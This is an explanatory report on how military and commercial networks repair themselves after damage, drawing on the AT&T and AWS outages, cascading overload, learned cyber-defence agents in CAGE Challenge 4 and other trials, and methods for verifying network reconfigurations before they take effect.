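AT&T (1990) traced the collapse of its long-distance telephone network on 15 January 1990 to a routine recovery at one switch in New York:

1. The switch had a minor hardware fault and stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds. The switches connected to it marked it as out of service.
2. It recovered and began sending calls again. When a connected switch received the first call, it started updating its records to show that New York was back.
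3. A software flaw left the processor doing this update vulnerable for several seconds. If two call messages arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other during that time, they damaged its data, and it had to reset.
4. A backup processor took over, and another closely spaced pair of messages disabled it in the same way.
5. As the affected switches recovered, they sent out their own waiting calls and disrupted their neighbours in turn.

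About half the calls on AT&T's long-distance network failed during a nine-hour disruption, according to *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance* (Sims, 1990). The backups offered little protection because they had the same flaw. All 114 switches had received the same faulty update, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper based on press reports and books.

AT&T had installed that update in December to give switches faster access to a backup signalling network. The company said it had tested the software rigorously in laboratories, and that traffic on the day of the collapse was lighter than on a normal Monday. Standard recovery procedures failed, but engineers eventually stabilised the network by suspending traffic on the backup signalling links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the vulnerable processors.

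### Amazon, October 2025

The outage in Amazon's Northern Virginia region began with two copies of the Enactor, a program that publishes updated addresses for the DynamoDB database. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that other programs find the database through DNS, the internet's address directory. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of addresses, and three copies of the Enactor publish it. They run independently in separate zones, so that losing one doesn't stop the updates.

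On the night of 19 October, one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the published one and then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, a second Enactor published a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which left DynamoDB's main record in the region with no addresses. The deletion also left the system in a state that none of the Enactors could repair, so engineers had to intervene.

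| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 October, 23:48 | The address record becomes empty, and new connections to DynamoDB fail |
| 20 October, 02:25 | Engineers finish restoring the address information |
| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the software that manages physical servers |
| 05:28 | That software works again, but a backlog of network settings remains |
| 06:52 | Monitoring detects unstable health checks |
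| 09:36 | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 14:09 | Engineers switch it back on |
| 14:20 | The disruption ends |

Restoring the addresses took 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the after-effects lasted almost 12 hours more, partly because of a backlog in the software that manages physical servers. That software has to renew a lease on each server regularly, and many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. It tried to renew them all, but the work took so long that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this.

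New virtual servers then started before their network settings had reached them. Health checks on these working machines failed at first and succeeded a little later, so the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, kept removing and restoring them. The constant changes overloaded the health-check system, and its delays triggered automatic failover, which took more working capacity out of service.

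Automated repairs in Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, added to the damage. When login credentials expired on some of its machines, Redshift tried to replace them, but no replacements could start. The unfinished repair left the affected customers' databases unavailable, and AWS didn't finish restoring them until 04:05 the next day.

### Overload that spreads

Failover moves work to the survivors, which may not have room for it. Suppose four servers share their work equally and each runs at 80% of capacity. If one fails, the other three must each carry 4 × 80% / 3, or about 107%. If the extra load makes them crash one after another, it grows quickly:

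| Servers left | Load on each |
|---|---|
| 4 | 80% |
| 3 | 107% |
| 2 | 160% |
| 1 | 320% |

In general, if n servers run at a share u of their capacity and k fail, the survivors can carry the work only if

u × n / (n − k) ≤ 1, which gives u ≤ (n − k) / n.

Four servers can therefore run at up to 75% of capacity if they must survive one loss, but only at 50% if they must survive two. Refusing some requests can also stop the collapse. In the example, refusing about 6% of them after the first loss would keep the three remaining servers at 100%.

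Once the collapse has started, the load has to fall far below the level that triggered it. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a service that runs well at 10,000 requests per second and starts crashing at 11,000. Cutting the load to 9,000 almost certainly won't stop the crashes, because most of the servers are down by then. If only a tenth of them are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000.

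Repeated requests can also keep an overload going after its cause has disappeared. If three layers of software each try a failed request four times, one user action can produce 64 (4³) requests to the database. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30. Clients repeated any unanswered request every four steps. After a long enough surge, these repeats kept the server's backlog growing even when new requests had returned to 30 per step.

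A network's own repairs can bring it down, in what researchers call a metastable failure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that such failures stem from a cycle in which each component's attempt to stabilise itself disturbs another. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites an earlier study of 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, more than half of which were sustained by repeated requests. That study also attributed at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to metastable failure. These counts cover only incidents that researchers learned of, so they can't show how often networks in general fail this way.

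The 2007 Skype crash began with a Windows update, according to Fortt (2007) in *EBay*. The update made millions of users' computers restart at about the same time, which flooded Skype with log-in requests and removed machines that helped carry its traffic. Skype said a bug then kept the network from healing itself quickly.

In 2010, a separate failure at Skype resembled the four-server example. After 25% to 30% of the computers that served as its directories crashed, the extra traffic triggered protective shutdowns in most of the others, according to Fierce Network's *Outage fuels Skype network upgrades*.

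Repairs that add links can overload nodes too. *Algorithms for Self-Healing Networks* (Trehan, 2010) shows a simple repair method that gives one node three extra links over three losses. DASH limits how many links a node gains, but not how much traffic they bring. A relay could stay within DASH's limit and still receive more messages than its radio can send.

### Controllers that undo each other's work

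A controller that reacts too strongly can switch back and forth without settling. Suppose two radio links can each carry 60 units of traffic, and all 100 units are on link A. Every ten seconds, a controller measures both loads and moves some traffic to the less busy link:

amount moved = K × (load on the busier link − load on the other)

| Adjustment | Load on A and B if K = 1 | Load on A and B if K = 0.25 |
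|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 |
| First | 0 and 100 | 75 and 25 |
| Second | 100 and 0 | 62.5 and 37.5 |
| Third | 0 and 100 | 56 and 44 |

With K = 1, the controller keeps overloading one link and then the other. With K = 0.25, both links are within their limit after the third adjustment. With K = 0.5, a single controller balances the links in one step. But if two controllers both use 0.5 and act on the same measurements, together they move 100 units and cause the same endless switching as K = 1.

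Such switching can look like a repeated rise and fall in the number of active servers rather than an overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found a failure of this kind at a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users.

Amazon's two Enactors conflicted because one relied on a check that had gone out of date. Slower adjustments wouldn't have fixed that. A common protection is to compare version numbers when writing a change and reject it if a newer plan is already in place. In a command network split by jamming, the two sides can't compare versions, so a quorum rule would have to stop one of them from changing shared settings.

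### Slower repairs, safer repairs

Damping makes a controller respond less strongly or wait longer before responding. In the two-link example, damping brings both links within their limits in 30 seconds, while a single well-tuned controller with K = 0.5 needs only 10. The ARPANET used another form of damping, in which a line had to perform well for about 60 seconds before it could carry data again. This prevents repeated switching on an unreliable link. But if a short burst of jamming restarts the wait, a jammer that transmits once every 50 seconds could keep the link out of use indefinitely.

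Rate limits restrict how much a controller can change in a given time. After the 2025 outage, AWS announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. If a brigade's software can move only one service per minute, a false alarm can't displace 20 services at once, but after a real strike the last of the 20 will wait 20 minutes. A higher limit for the most urgent services would shorten their wait.

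Limiting repeated requests also adds delay if clients wait longer after each failure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest having their simulated server process new requests before repeats instead. This can prevent the self-sustaining overload without making clients wait longer between attempts.

Spare capacity doesn't slow anything down, but it requires money and equipment. In one of Google's examples, each cluster fails above 5,000 requests per second and the peak load is 19,000. Four clusters can handle the peak, so a service that must survive the loss of two clusters needs six. A command post would have to transport, power and hide the extra machines.

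Staged recovery brings users or machines back gradually. Suppose jamming stops and 200 radios try to log in at once to a server that can handle ten log-ins per second. If each radio gives up after five seconds and tries again, the server will have handled only 50 log-ins when the other 150 radios send new requests. Spreading the first attempts randomly over 30 seconds reduces the average to about seven attempts per second, but delays each radio by an average of 15 seconds. Users with urgent needs could go first. In the 2025 outage, AWS took almost two and a half hours to lift its limits on requests for new virtual servers.

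People also need a way to stop automatic repairs. AWS engineers restored working capacity by switching off automatic failover, but not until 2 hours and 44 minutes after monitoring detected the problem. For the next four and a half hours, they would have had to handle any real zone failure without automatic failover. A manual stop needs a path that works when the main network doesn't, as the ARPANET engineers discovered. In a command network, that path gives the enemy another signal to locate and another entry point to attack.

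Rosen proposed an automatic stop for the ARPANET. If one process used too many of an IMP's resources, the IMP would suspend normal service and wait for operators to restart it. He assumed that this check would not raise false alarms. A false alarm that reached every IMP could shut down a healthy network.

Protective measures need regular use, because software that rarely runs often fails when it is needed. Google recommends keeping a few servers close to overload to exercise their protections, and building a quick way to turn off complicated protections. Testing recovery at full scale is harder. *The Skype Outage* (2007) points out that a laboratory rarely has enough machines to reproduce a failure that appears only under heavy load. Checking one repair before it takes effect may also miss a problem that arises when hundreds of nodes make the same repair at the same time.

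### Would learned controllers do better?

The published accounts of the ARPANET, AT&T and Amazon failures describe fixed procedures and mention no learned controller. Any answer about learned controllers is therefore an inference from how those failures happened.

A trained controller would probably not have prevented the ARPANET or AT&T collapse, because the flaws were in software that any controller would have relied on. Training could make a similar failure more likely if every node ran the same trained policy. An input that led one copy to reset a healthy neighbour could lead copies throughout the network to do so, just as the same flawed software disabled AT&T's main processors and their backups. Using different policies on different nodes would reduce this danger, but engineers would then have to test how the policies interact.

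Learned controllers seem more promising for handling overload. If a simulator makes overloaded servers crash, a policy trained in it could learn to keep some capacity free, or to drop supply reports before moving a map service. But if the reward counts only the traffic delivered in the next minute, it favors running every surviving server close to 100% load. The drone experiments didn't score the load on each node, so they can't show which behavior a policy would learn.

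A policy could also learn to avoid repeated switching if each change reduced its reward. It would have to train alongside the other controllers it will work with, since two policies trained separately might overreact together like the controllers with K = 0.5. Even then, the problem could return if the delay or the number of controllers changed. A shared plan, like the PhyGAIL drones' agreed meeting point, might help separate copies of a policy work together.

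Outdated information would remain a problem, since a policy can't reliably detect an old plan that has no version number or timestamp. Adding a learned controller to a network that already has automatic routing and failover could make conflicts more likely, because one more program would be changing the same settings. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving each setting a single controller and by enforcing rate limits and minimum spare capacity outside the policy.

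A faulty learned policy would probably also be harder to correct. The ARPANET's engineers traced their problem to one comparison and planned a fix that changed a single symbol. A neural network usually has no single line to correct, so engineers would have to retrain and retest it. They would need a simpler repair method in the meantime. AWS disabled its Planner and Enactors worldwide while it worked on a fix, but a command network under fire may not be able to go without automatic repair for that long.

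## Do learned policies cope with damage and attackers they were not trained on?

Training raises a policy's average reward over the failures in its simulator, but doesn't guarantee that the policy will handle other failures well. In a battle, the network may have a different layout or lose nodes in a pattern not seen in training. Some of the policy's inputs may be missing because a strike destroyed the sensor or link that supplied them. The enemy can also watch how the network responds and change its attacks.

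Suppose a policy has to place a brigade's services after a strike. One vehicle running everything delivers 100 units of traffic a minute, or nothing if the enemy hits it. Two vehicles sharing the work deliver 90 units, or 45 if the enemy hits one of them. If p is the chance of such a hit, the averages are

one vehicle: 100 × (1 − p)

two vehicles: 90 × (1 − p) + 45 × p

If the simulator sets p, the chance of a hit, at 5%, using one vehicle averages 95 points and using two averages about 88, so the policy learns to use one. An enemy who notices that radio traffic always gathers around a single vehicle may hit it 40% of the time. One vehicle then averages 60 and two average 72. Using two becomes the better choice when p passes about 18%, but a policy that stopped learning when training ended will keep choosing one.

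Researchers call the difference between a training environment and a real system the sim-to-real gap. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that agents can learn the quirks of a simple simulator, score well there and then behave unpredictably on a real network. Performance can also drop sharply between two simulators. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, trained software agents to attack networks in one simulator and tested them in another. With hand-written translation between the two, the agents won 99.1% of the time in the simulator they were trained in and 47.4% in the other.

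### CAGE Challenge 4

Much of the evidence on learned network defence comes from the CAGE challenges, run by TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The partnership opened the fourth challenge in February 2024 and announced the results in May (TTCP, 2024). In *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues say they designed that challenge to test teams of agents because a single agent struggles with a large network.

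The simulated network supports a three-phase, military-style mission. It has two deployed networks, each with two security zones, and a headquarters network. Four agents each defend one zone of up to 16 machines, and a fifth defends the headquarters network of up to 48. Each agent receives alerts only from the area it defends and can send the others very short messages. Some alerts are false, and some attacks trigger no alert. The attacker starts in an undefended contractor's network.

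An agent can inspect a machine, remove malicious software, set up a decoy, block traffic or restore the machine to a clean state. Restoring takes five time steps and interrupts the machine's work. The team loses points when simulated users can't work or reach services and when the attacker does damage, so scores are negative and the best are closest to zero.

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) reports that the best entries used hand-written heuristics or kept track of past observations and actions. Learning alone therefore doesn't explain their success. One leading defender with public code, KEEP, uses a graph neural network and scored −193.68 on the leaderboard. Another, H-MARL Expert, splits decisions between higher and lower policies, and its developers reported a score of −129.53.

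Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) reproduced both scores in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* and found that small differences mean little. Two identical copies of KEEP differed by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 test runs because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. First and second place on the leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart.

If an agent is still busy with one action, the simulator silently discards any new order, but it deducts a point for a discarded restore order as if it had run. KEEP avoids this penalty by checking whether the agent is free. Without that check, the same trained policy lost about 100 more points per run.

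This quirk complicates comparisons with hand-written rules. By KEEP's criterion, 65.2% of the restores made by one of Rice and colleagues' rules were correct, against 45.6% of KEEP's. When the rule sent orders without waiting for agents to become free, it scored 333 points below KEEP, almost entirely because of the penalties. When it waited, the tests did not show a clear difference between the two scores.

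Other comparisons are also mixed. In the second CAGE challenge, a trained agent clearly beat a rule that could only restore machines, according to *Beyond CAGE* (2022). *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, a summary of six UK defence projects, reports that learned defenders outperformed rules written by experts. In a separate contest, the AICA Challenge, only one machine-learning entry finished at least three scenarios with a score comparable to the hand-written agent's, and it had reused part of that agent's code. Learned defenders can beat simple rules, but these results don't establish that they beat the best rules an expert could write.

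### A harsher attacker

The attacker in CAGE Challenge 4 follows a script with fixed probabilities. Rice and colleagues made it seize control of machines faster, do damage more often and return to machines it already held, but gave it no new kinds of action. KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843, so both lost about six times as many points as before.

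A stronger attacker would hurt any defender, so this drop alone doesn't prove that the policies chose badly. Rice and colleagues also added a simple rule that was given the list of machines the attacker held and ordered restores. It recovered between 59% and 67% of the extra loss, so much of the damage was avoidable, though only with complete information that no real defender has. The test can't show how much of the loss came from the policies' poor choices and how much from their missing observations.

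Retraining the same design can also give a different result. Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's training program and then trained KEEP three times. The final scores ranged from −317 to −190. An army that approved one trained policy would therefore have to test each retrained version as if it were new.

### TERLA: one agent for several layouts

Dudman and Bull's TERLA, from November 2025, is meant to keep working without retraining when machines join or leave the network. It turns its observations into a graph and compresses them into a list of 70 numbers, whatever the size of the network. From these it selects one of five actions:

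- do nothing
- check the machine with the fewest signs of compromise
- remove malicious software from the machine with the most signs
- restore that machine to a clean state
- set up a decoy on it

TERLA learns which action to take, but a fixed rule written by people then picks the machine. The rule ranks machines with both suspicious programs and suspicious connections as most compromised, followed by those with only suspicious programs and then those with only suspicious connections.

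Two changes helped with training. Agents received no new observations while they were busy, so they couldn't learn from orders that the simulator had discarded, and each agent's reward depended only on the health of its own part of the network. Dudman and Bull compared five separate TERLA agents, and a single TERLA agent copied into all five positions, with ordinary agents trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, over 100 runs of 500 steps each.

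| Defender | Average score | Standard deviation | Loss avoided compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | −6,650 | 1,420 | 0% |
| PPO with TERLA's two training changes only | −6,300 | 940 | 5% |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 1,049 | 23% |
| Ordinary PPO | −2,825 | 912 | 58% |
| Five separate TERLA agents | −2,773 | 917 | 58% |
| One TERLA agent, copied five times | −2,048 | 799 | 69% |

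The separate TERLA agents did no better than ordinary PPO. Their lead of 52 points is well within the random variation of about 130 points expected for such a comparison. The single agent's lead of 777 points is too large to be random variation, and the agent probably benefited from learning in all five positions at once. TERLA agents acted in only 6% to 7% of steps, while ordinary PPO agents acted in about a third. Fewer actions would be an advantage in a command network, where each repair can interrupt someone's work.

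This is good evidence that one policy can run on networks of different sizes. It is weaker evidence that the policy can handle unfamiliar networks, because Dudman and Bull tested the single agent in the same five positions where it had trained. They also did not compare it with a hand-written defender. KEEP and H-MARL Expert lost far fewer points on the same challenge, though the set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison.

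CAGE Challenge 4 has more realistic features than many simulators, including false alerts, ordinary users and actions that take time. But its machines are simulated, its attacker follows a script, and it doesn't model radios, terrain or missile strikes. Dudman and Bull recommend next trying TERLA on a network with real detection software, as an adviser to people.

### A language model that assigns specialist agents

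*Enhancing Cloud Network Resilience via a Robust LLM-Empowered Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes CyberOps-Bots, a system in which a language model directs several small learned agents. One kind of agent patches weaknesses, a second isolates machines to block an attack, a third cleans infected machines, and a fourth returns isolated machines to service.

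At each step, software describes the state of the network in words, including how close the attacker is to important servers. A language model small enough to run on a laptop, Qwen3-8B, reads this description and a record of recent attacks. It reasons about what to do, then assigns specialists to parts of the network or orders an action directly. Because the description is text, it can cover 30 machines or 450 without the model having to change.

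Peng and colleagues varied the network's size, the attackers' behaviour and the number of attackers (six to eight). All five baselines were multi-agent learning methods. The table gives results from the first scenario, in which the researchers kept changing a 30-machine network, and from two later tests that added an eighth attacker. The early rewards are averages over the first ten runs after that change.

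| Measure | CyberOps-Bots | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Machines neither compromised nor isolated | 91% | 84% |
| Average length of a run, in steps | 97.3 | 44.1 |
| Early reward, attackers seeking weak machines | −0.24 | −4.91 |
| Early reward, attackers heading for key servers | −2.22 | −5.87 |

Peng and colleagues' main claim is that network availability is 68.5% higher with CyberOps-Bots. In the first scenario, however, its share of healthy machines was only seven percentage points above that of the best baseline. CyberOps-Bots also did worse when attackers went straight for important servers, though it still beat the baselines.

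The language model's reasoning contained false statements or wrongly formatted commands in 8.9% of decisions. After the system's multi-step checks, 0.71% of final decisions still had such errors. Removing the record of past attacks cut the share of healthy machines from about 90% to 69%. Each decision took about a third of a second, compared with about a tenth for the baselines. The slower speed would still be fast enough for many repairs if a field computer could match it.

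A person could also change the system's priorities in plain language. When Peng and colleagues told it to protect the main server group, the share of healthy machines there rose from 84.8% to 91.1%. A small drawback was that the average run became about three steps shorter.

The study didn't compare the language model with a hand-written dispatcher, such as one that sends the isolating agent whenever an attacker gets within two links of an important server. So it can't show how much of the benefit came from the model and how much from the specialists and the well-chosen measurements.

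The simulator, Yawning Titan, is also much simpler than CAGE Challenge 4. An attack succeeds with a probability set by the attacker's skill, s, and the machine's vulnerability, v:

chance of success = s² / (s + 1 − v), up to a maximum of 1

If s is 0.5 and v is 0.6, the chance is 0.25 / 0.9, or 28%. Peng and colleagues based the network's layout and weaknesses on a public dataset of attacks, but they generated the attacks in the test by drawing from this formula. No real software ran on the simulated machines. They also left out attacks that feed false observations to the language model, which are a serious danger for any central planner.

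### False alarms on a network of virtual machines

A Swedish experiment came closer to real conditions. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained policies in a simulator and then tested them on 37 virtual machines running Windows and Linux. An automated attacker tried to spread through the network for two hours. Simulated employees exchanged emails and opened files, which raised many false alerts.

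Every 30 seconds, the defender could shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network or wait. One defender was a hand-written rule that acted against every machine with an alert. Nyberg and colleagues trained one learned policy on accurate alerts and another on alerts with random errors. In the second policy's training, each attack step had a 1% chance of triggering an alert when it hadn't happened and a 1% chance of triggering none when it had. Five people with experience of reading logs did the same task. The table shows the average combined penalty for the attack and the defence, so lower is better.

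| Defender | Focused attacker, no users | Focused attacker, users | Wide-ranging attacker, users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2,904 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written rule | 4,721 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Policy trained on accurate alerts | 6,307 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Policy trained with errors | 3,214 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | Not tested | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against the focused attacker, every automatic defender did more harm than doing nothing. When ordinary users were present, losses roughly doubled under the rule and under the policy trained on accurate alerts, mostly because both shut down or cut off healthy machines. The policy trained on alerts with errors beat the rule in every setting, while the policy trained on accurate alerts did worse than the rule. So the quality of the training examples mattered more than whether people or an algorithm had produced the defence.

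The people did far better than any software against the wide-ranging attacker, but only two of them faced it. They had two hours and a network of 37 machines. Commanders can't judge from this result how people would cope with a larger network or a faster attack.

Several faults came from the connection between the policy and the machines. In an early version, cutting a machine off also blocked its alerts, so the defender could not see what happened there next. Some commands never ran because a queue was full, but the software treated them as completed. Simulated users switched machines back on after the defender had turned them off, until the researchers disabled that ability. A technical mistake kept one kind of attack step out of the policy's observations. A policy trained in a simulator where every command works and every sensor reports gets no practice with such faults.

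*FOE-Dreamer* (2026) tries to narrow the gap by training a defender directly on virtual machines running real software, but the virtual network still has no real attackers or users. Rice and colleagues knew of no production network where reinforcement learning chose the defender's responses.

### Attackers who exploit repair

The false alerts in the Swedish test came from ordinary work, but an enemy could forge similar ones to get healthy machines shut down. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad) describes attackers who disturb a network's measurements so that automatic defences overreact or mistake normal behaviour for an attack.

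Captured nodes can also send the controller false reports. A captured server might report plenty of spare capacity, so that the repair software moves the targeting service onto it. Or it might keep reporting that a damaged link works, which delays the repair. These are Byzantine faults, and a policy trained only on crashes would not have learned to detect false reports.

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that learned command agents performed much worse when an adversary added noise to their inputs. The agents were trained to direct forces in a version of the computer game StarCraft II, not to repair a network, so the result establishes the weakness but doesn't measure how much harm it would do in a command system.

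Hand-written rules are vulnerable to the same deception. In the Swedish test, the rule treated every alert as true, so anyone who could raise an alert could have triggered it. Under hot-potato routing, a captured station could attract traffic by reporting false distances. An enemy who obtains a rule can also work out which false report will trigger it, whereas a learned policy's response may be harder to predict. But secrecy is weak protection, since an enemy may capture a copy of the policy or observe it over time.

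The advantage of rules is that engineers can often calculate their worst result. Suppose a rule isolates a node only if three of its neighbours independently report a fault. Two captured neighbours can't trigger it, whatever they report. If the rule also allows only two isolations per hour, three captured neighbours could remove only two healthy nodes in that time. But requiring three reports delays action against a real intruder when only two neighbours can observe the fault.

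Engineers can put the same limits on a learned policy by requiring independent confirmation before it acts and capping the share of services it may place on any one node. The policy then chooses only among repairs that these rules allow. Training with false reports should also help, as it did in Sweden, but it mainly prepares the policy for the kinds of deception its trainers anticipated. Byzantine quorums protect a shared record against a limited number of captured nodes, but they don't verify that a sensor's original report was true.

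### The Army's warning about the NGC2 prototype

The US Army's early NGC2 prototype had more basic security problems. In a September 2025 memo, which Breaking Defense and Reuters reported in October, the Army's chief technology officer rated it "very high risk" and warned that an enemy could probably gain lasting access without detection.

Any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of security clearance or need. The system didn't log what users did, so the Army couldn't trace misuse. It also ran third-party applications that had not passed the Army's security checks. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

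The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of the normal process for finding and fixing such problems, and the Army said it had dealt with the critical ones. Anduril, which led the work, called the memo an outdated snapshot. Palantir, which supplied some of the software, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. These replies concern later versions or one company's part of the system, so they can all be true even if the memo was accurate.

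Nothing in the public accounts suggests that a learned policy was repairing this prototype. If one were, weak access control would matter more. A user with too much access to an ordinary system can read or change data. In a system that also reorganises itself, that user might edit the list of priorities and so change which unit keeps its link. An intruder who took over the repair software would have much the same power as one who captured a central network controller.

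Missing logs would make the damage harder to find and undo. If a targeting service moves during a battle, staff need to know whether the software was responding to a strike, a false report or an intruder's command. Nyberg and colleagues could distinguish real attacks from false alarms because their attacker kept a complete log of its actions. An army won't have a real enemy's log, so it has to rely on records of its own network, including what the repair software observed and changed.

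## Can a reorganisation be checked before it takes effect?

Before a damaged network reorganises, engineers may want to check that every battalion could still reach brigade headquarters under the new configuration. They may also want to check the intermediate steps, because a half-changed network can send messages round in circles, and the software that chose the change, so that they have reason to trust its next choice.

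Checking one proposed configuration is usually much easier than checking the software that proposed it, which may have to respond to millions of kinds of damage. An army could therefore use planning software that nobody fully understands, as long as something simpler and more reliable checks each proposal.

### How many tests are enough

The most direct way to check repair software is to damage a test network and see what the software does. If each of 50 nodes can be working or destroyed, there are 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁵. At one test per second, trying them all would take about 36 million years. But there are only 2,118,760 ways to lose exactly five nodes, and 100 computers working at the same speed could try those in six hours. A simulator can therefore test every combination of a few destroyed nodes, though this count leaves out broken links, captured nodes, the order of the losses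 and the traffic at the time.

For heavier damage, testers have to take a sample. If the software fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect score comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one bad repair every ten days, on average, in a network that makes 1,000 repairs a day.

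Published tests are much smaller. The PhyGAIL drone experiments used 50 cases for each combination of swarm size and damage. Even if all 50 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

The trials also have to resemble real damage. A flaw that appears in one damage pattern out of a million will barely affect the results of random tests, but an enemy who discovers it can trigger it every time.

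In fault injection, testers deliberately break parts of a running system. This can expose problems that simulators leave out, such as the full command queue in the Swedish cyber range, but it is slow. With 50 nodes and four kinds of fault (crash, lost messages, late messages and Byzantine behaviour), there are 200 single faults and 19,600 pairs of faults on different nodes. At ten minutes per test, the single faults take 33 hours and the pairs take 136 days.

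None of the agents tested solved all 90 problems in the SREGym benchmark, and even an agent that did could still have a failure rate of about 3%.

### Computing who can reach whom

Network verification tools replace many tests with one calculation. *Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) lists questions that are hard to answer about a large network, such as whether host A can reach host B, whether there are any loops, and what happens if someone removes one entry from a router. Its method treats each packet's header, which includes the packet's address, as a string of bits, and follows whole groups of headers through the network at once.

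Suppose packet headers have four bits, and x stands for either 0 or 1. A router forwards everything that matches 1xxx, which covers eight headers. A firewall behind it blocks the two that match 101x. Subtracting those two from the eight shows that the six headers matching 100x or 11xx can get through, without anyone having to send a test packet for each of the eight. Real headers have far more bits, but the calculation works the same way.

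Batfish, a tool that many large companies use, checks network configuration files before anyone installs them. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* that it models the routing protocols, works out how each router would forward traffic, and compares the result with rules such as "no packet from A reaches B". It can analyse thousands of nodes within minutes. Its mistakes come mostly from undocumented router behaviour, such as what a router does when its configuration refers to an undefined rule.

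Checking only the new configuration can miss unwanted side effects. *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a change at a large cloud provider that was meant to move one stream of traffic away from a region. The first attempt had no effect because routers in that region still advertised the old route as preferred. The second moved the traffic but also diverted another stream because of a typing error. The third fixed the error, but some of the traffic came back through the region because of an old fault in the link costs. The fourth attempt worked, after three weeks.

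Xu and colleagues' tool, Rela, compares the network before and after a change. An engineer specifies which paths should change and that everything else must stay the same. On a network with more than 1,000 routers, 93% of the high-risk changes could be described in fewer than ten terms, and Rela checked 80% of them within 20 minutes. A single change may affect more than 10,000 traffic groups, and engineers can examine only tens of groups a day by hand.

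A twenty-minute check is fast enough for a planned transfer between theatres but too slow for replacing a relay under fire. A brigade's network is much smaller, so its checks should be faster. But a check is only as accurate as the record of the network it uses, which may be wrong after a strike. A check can also go out of date before the change is made, as happened in Amazon's 2025 outage. Most open-source verification tools are still little used in production networks, according to *Aether* (2026), which names Batfish as an exception.

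### Checking for the next strike

A configuration that works now may fail when the enemy hits one more node. To guarantee a connection after any k links fail, software can look for k + 1 paths that share no link, since each failure can then break at most one of them. *Diagnosing and Repairing Distributed Routing Configurations Using Selective Symbolic Simulation* (2024) uses this method to repair faulty configurations.

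The paths must be separate physically as well as on the map. *Tiramisu* (2019) gives an example in which an earlier checker found two paths and reported that the network could survive any single failure. But both paths used the same physical link, so losing that link would have cut the connection.

*LIGHTYEAR* (2022) examines every route announcement that the routers' filters would allow. Failures can only remove some of these announcements, so a rule that holds for all of them also holds after any combination of node and link failures. An army could prove this way that secret traffic never leaves by an unprotected link. Proving that required traffic, such as fire orders, always arrives is harder, because the check must also show that a good route exists and that no other route displaces it.

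Proofs of delivery exist for particular designs. *Scalable Verification of Probabilistic Networks* (2019) automatically verified that, in one network layout, a data-centre routing scheme called F10 delivers all traffic after up to three failures. A simpler version tolerated only two. For networks in general, *Complexity of Perfect and Ideal Resilience Verification in Fast Re-Route Networks* (2026) shows that the time needed to check rerouting rules against every possible set of failures can grow exponentially with network size, under a standard assumption about hard problems.

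### Getting from the old configuration to the new one

Radios don't all change their routes at the same instant. *Decentralized Consistent Network Updates in SDN with ez-Segway* (2017) lists three conditions an update should meet throughout: no packet is lost unintentionally, no packet travels in a loop, and no link is given more traffic than it can carry.

Suppose a company sends reports to its brigade through relay 1 and then relay 2. The company is moving out of relay 1's range, and relay 2 is about to lose its line of sight to the brigade, so the software generates a plan to reverse the order of the relays.

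| Node | Old next step | New next step |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Relay 1 | Relay 2 |
| Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Brigade |
| Relay 2 | Brigade | Relay 1 |

If relay 2 changes before relay 1, each relay sends traffic to the other and the reports never arrive. If relay 1 changes first, the reports get through at every stage. The software should therefore instruct relay 1, wait for its confirmation and then instruct relay 2. If jamming blocks the confirmation, the update stops halfway, but reports still get through while the old links last.

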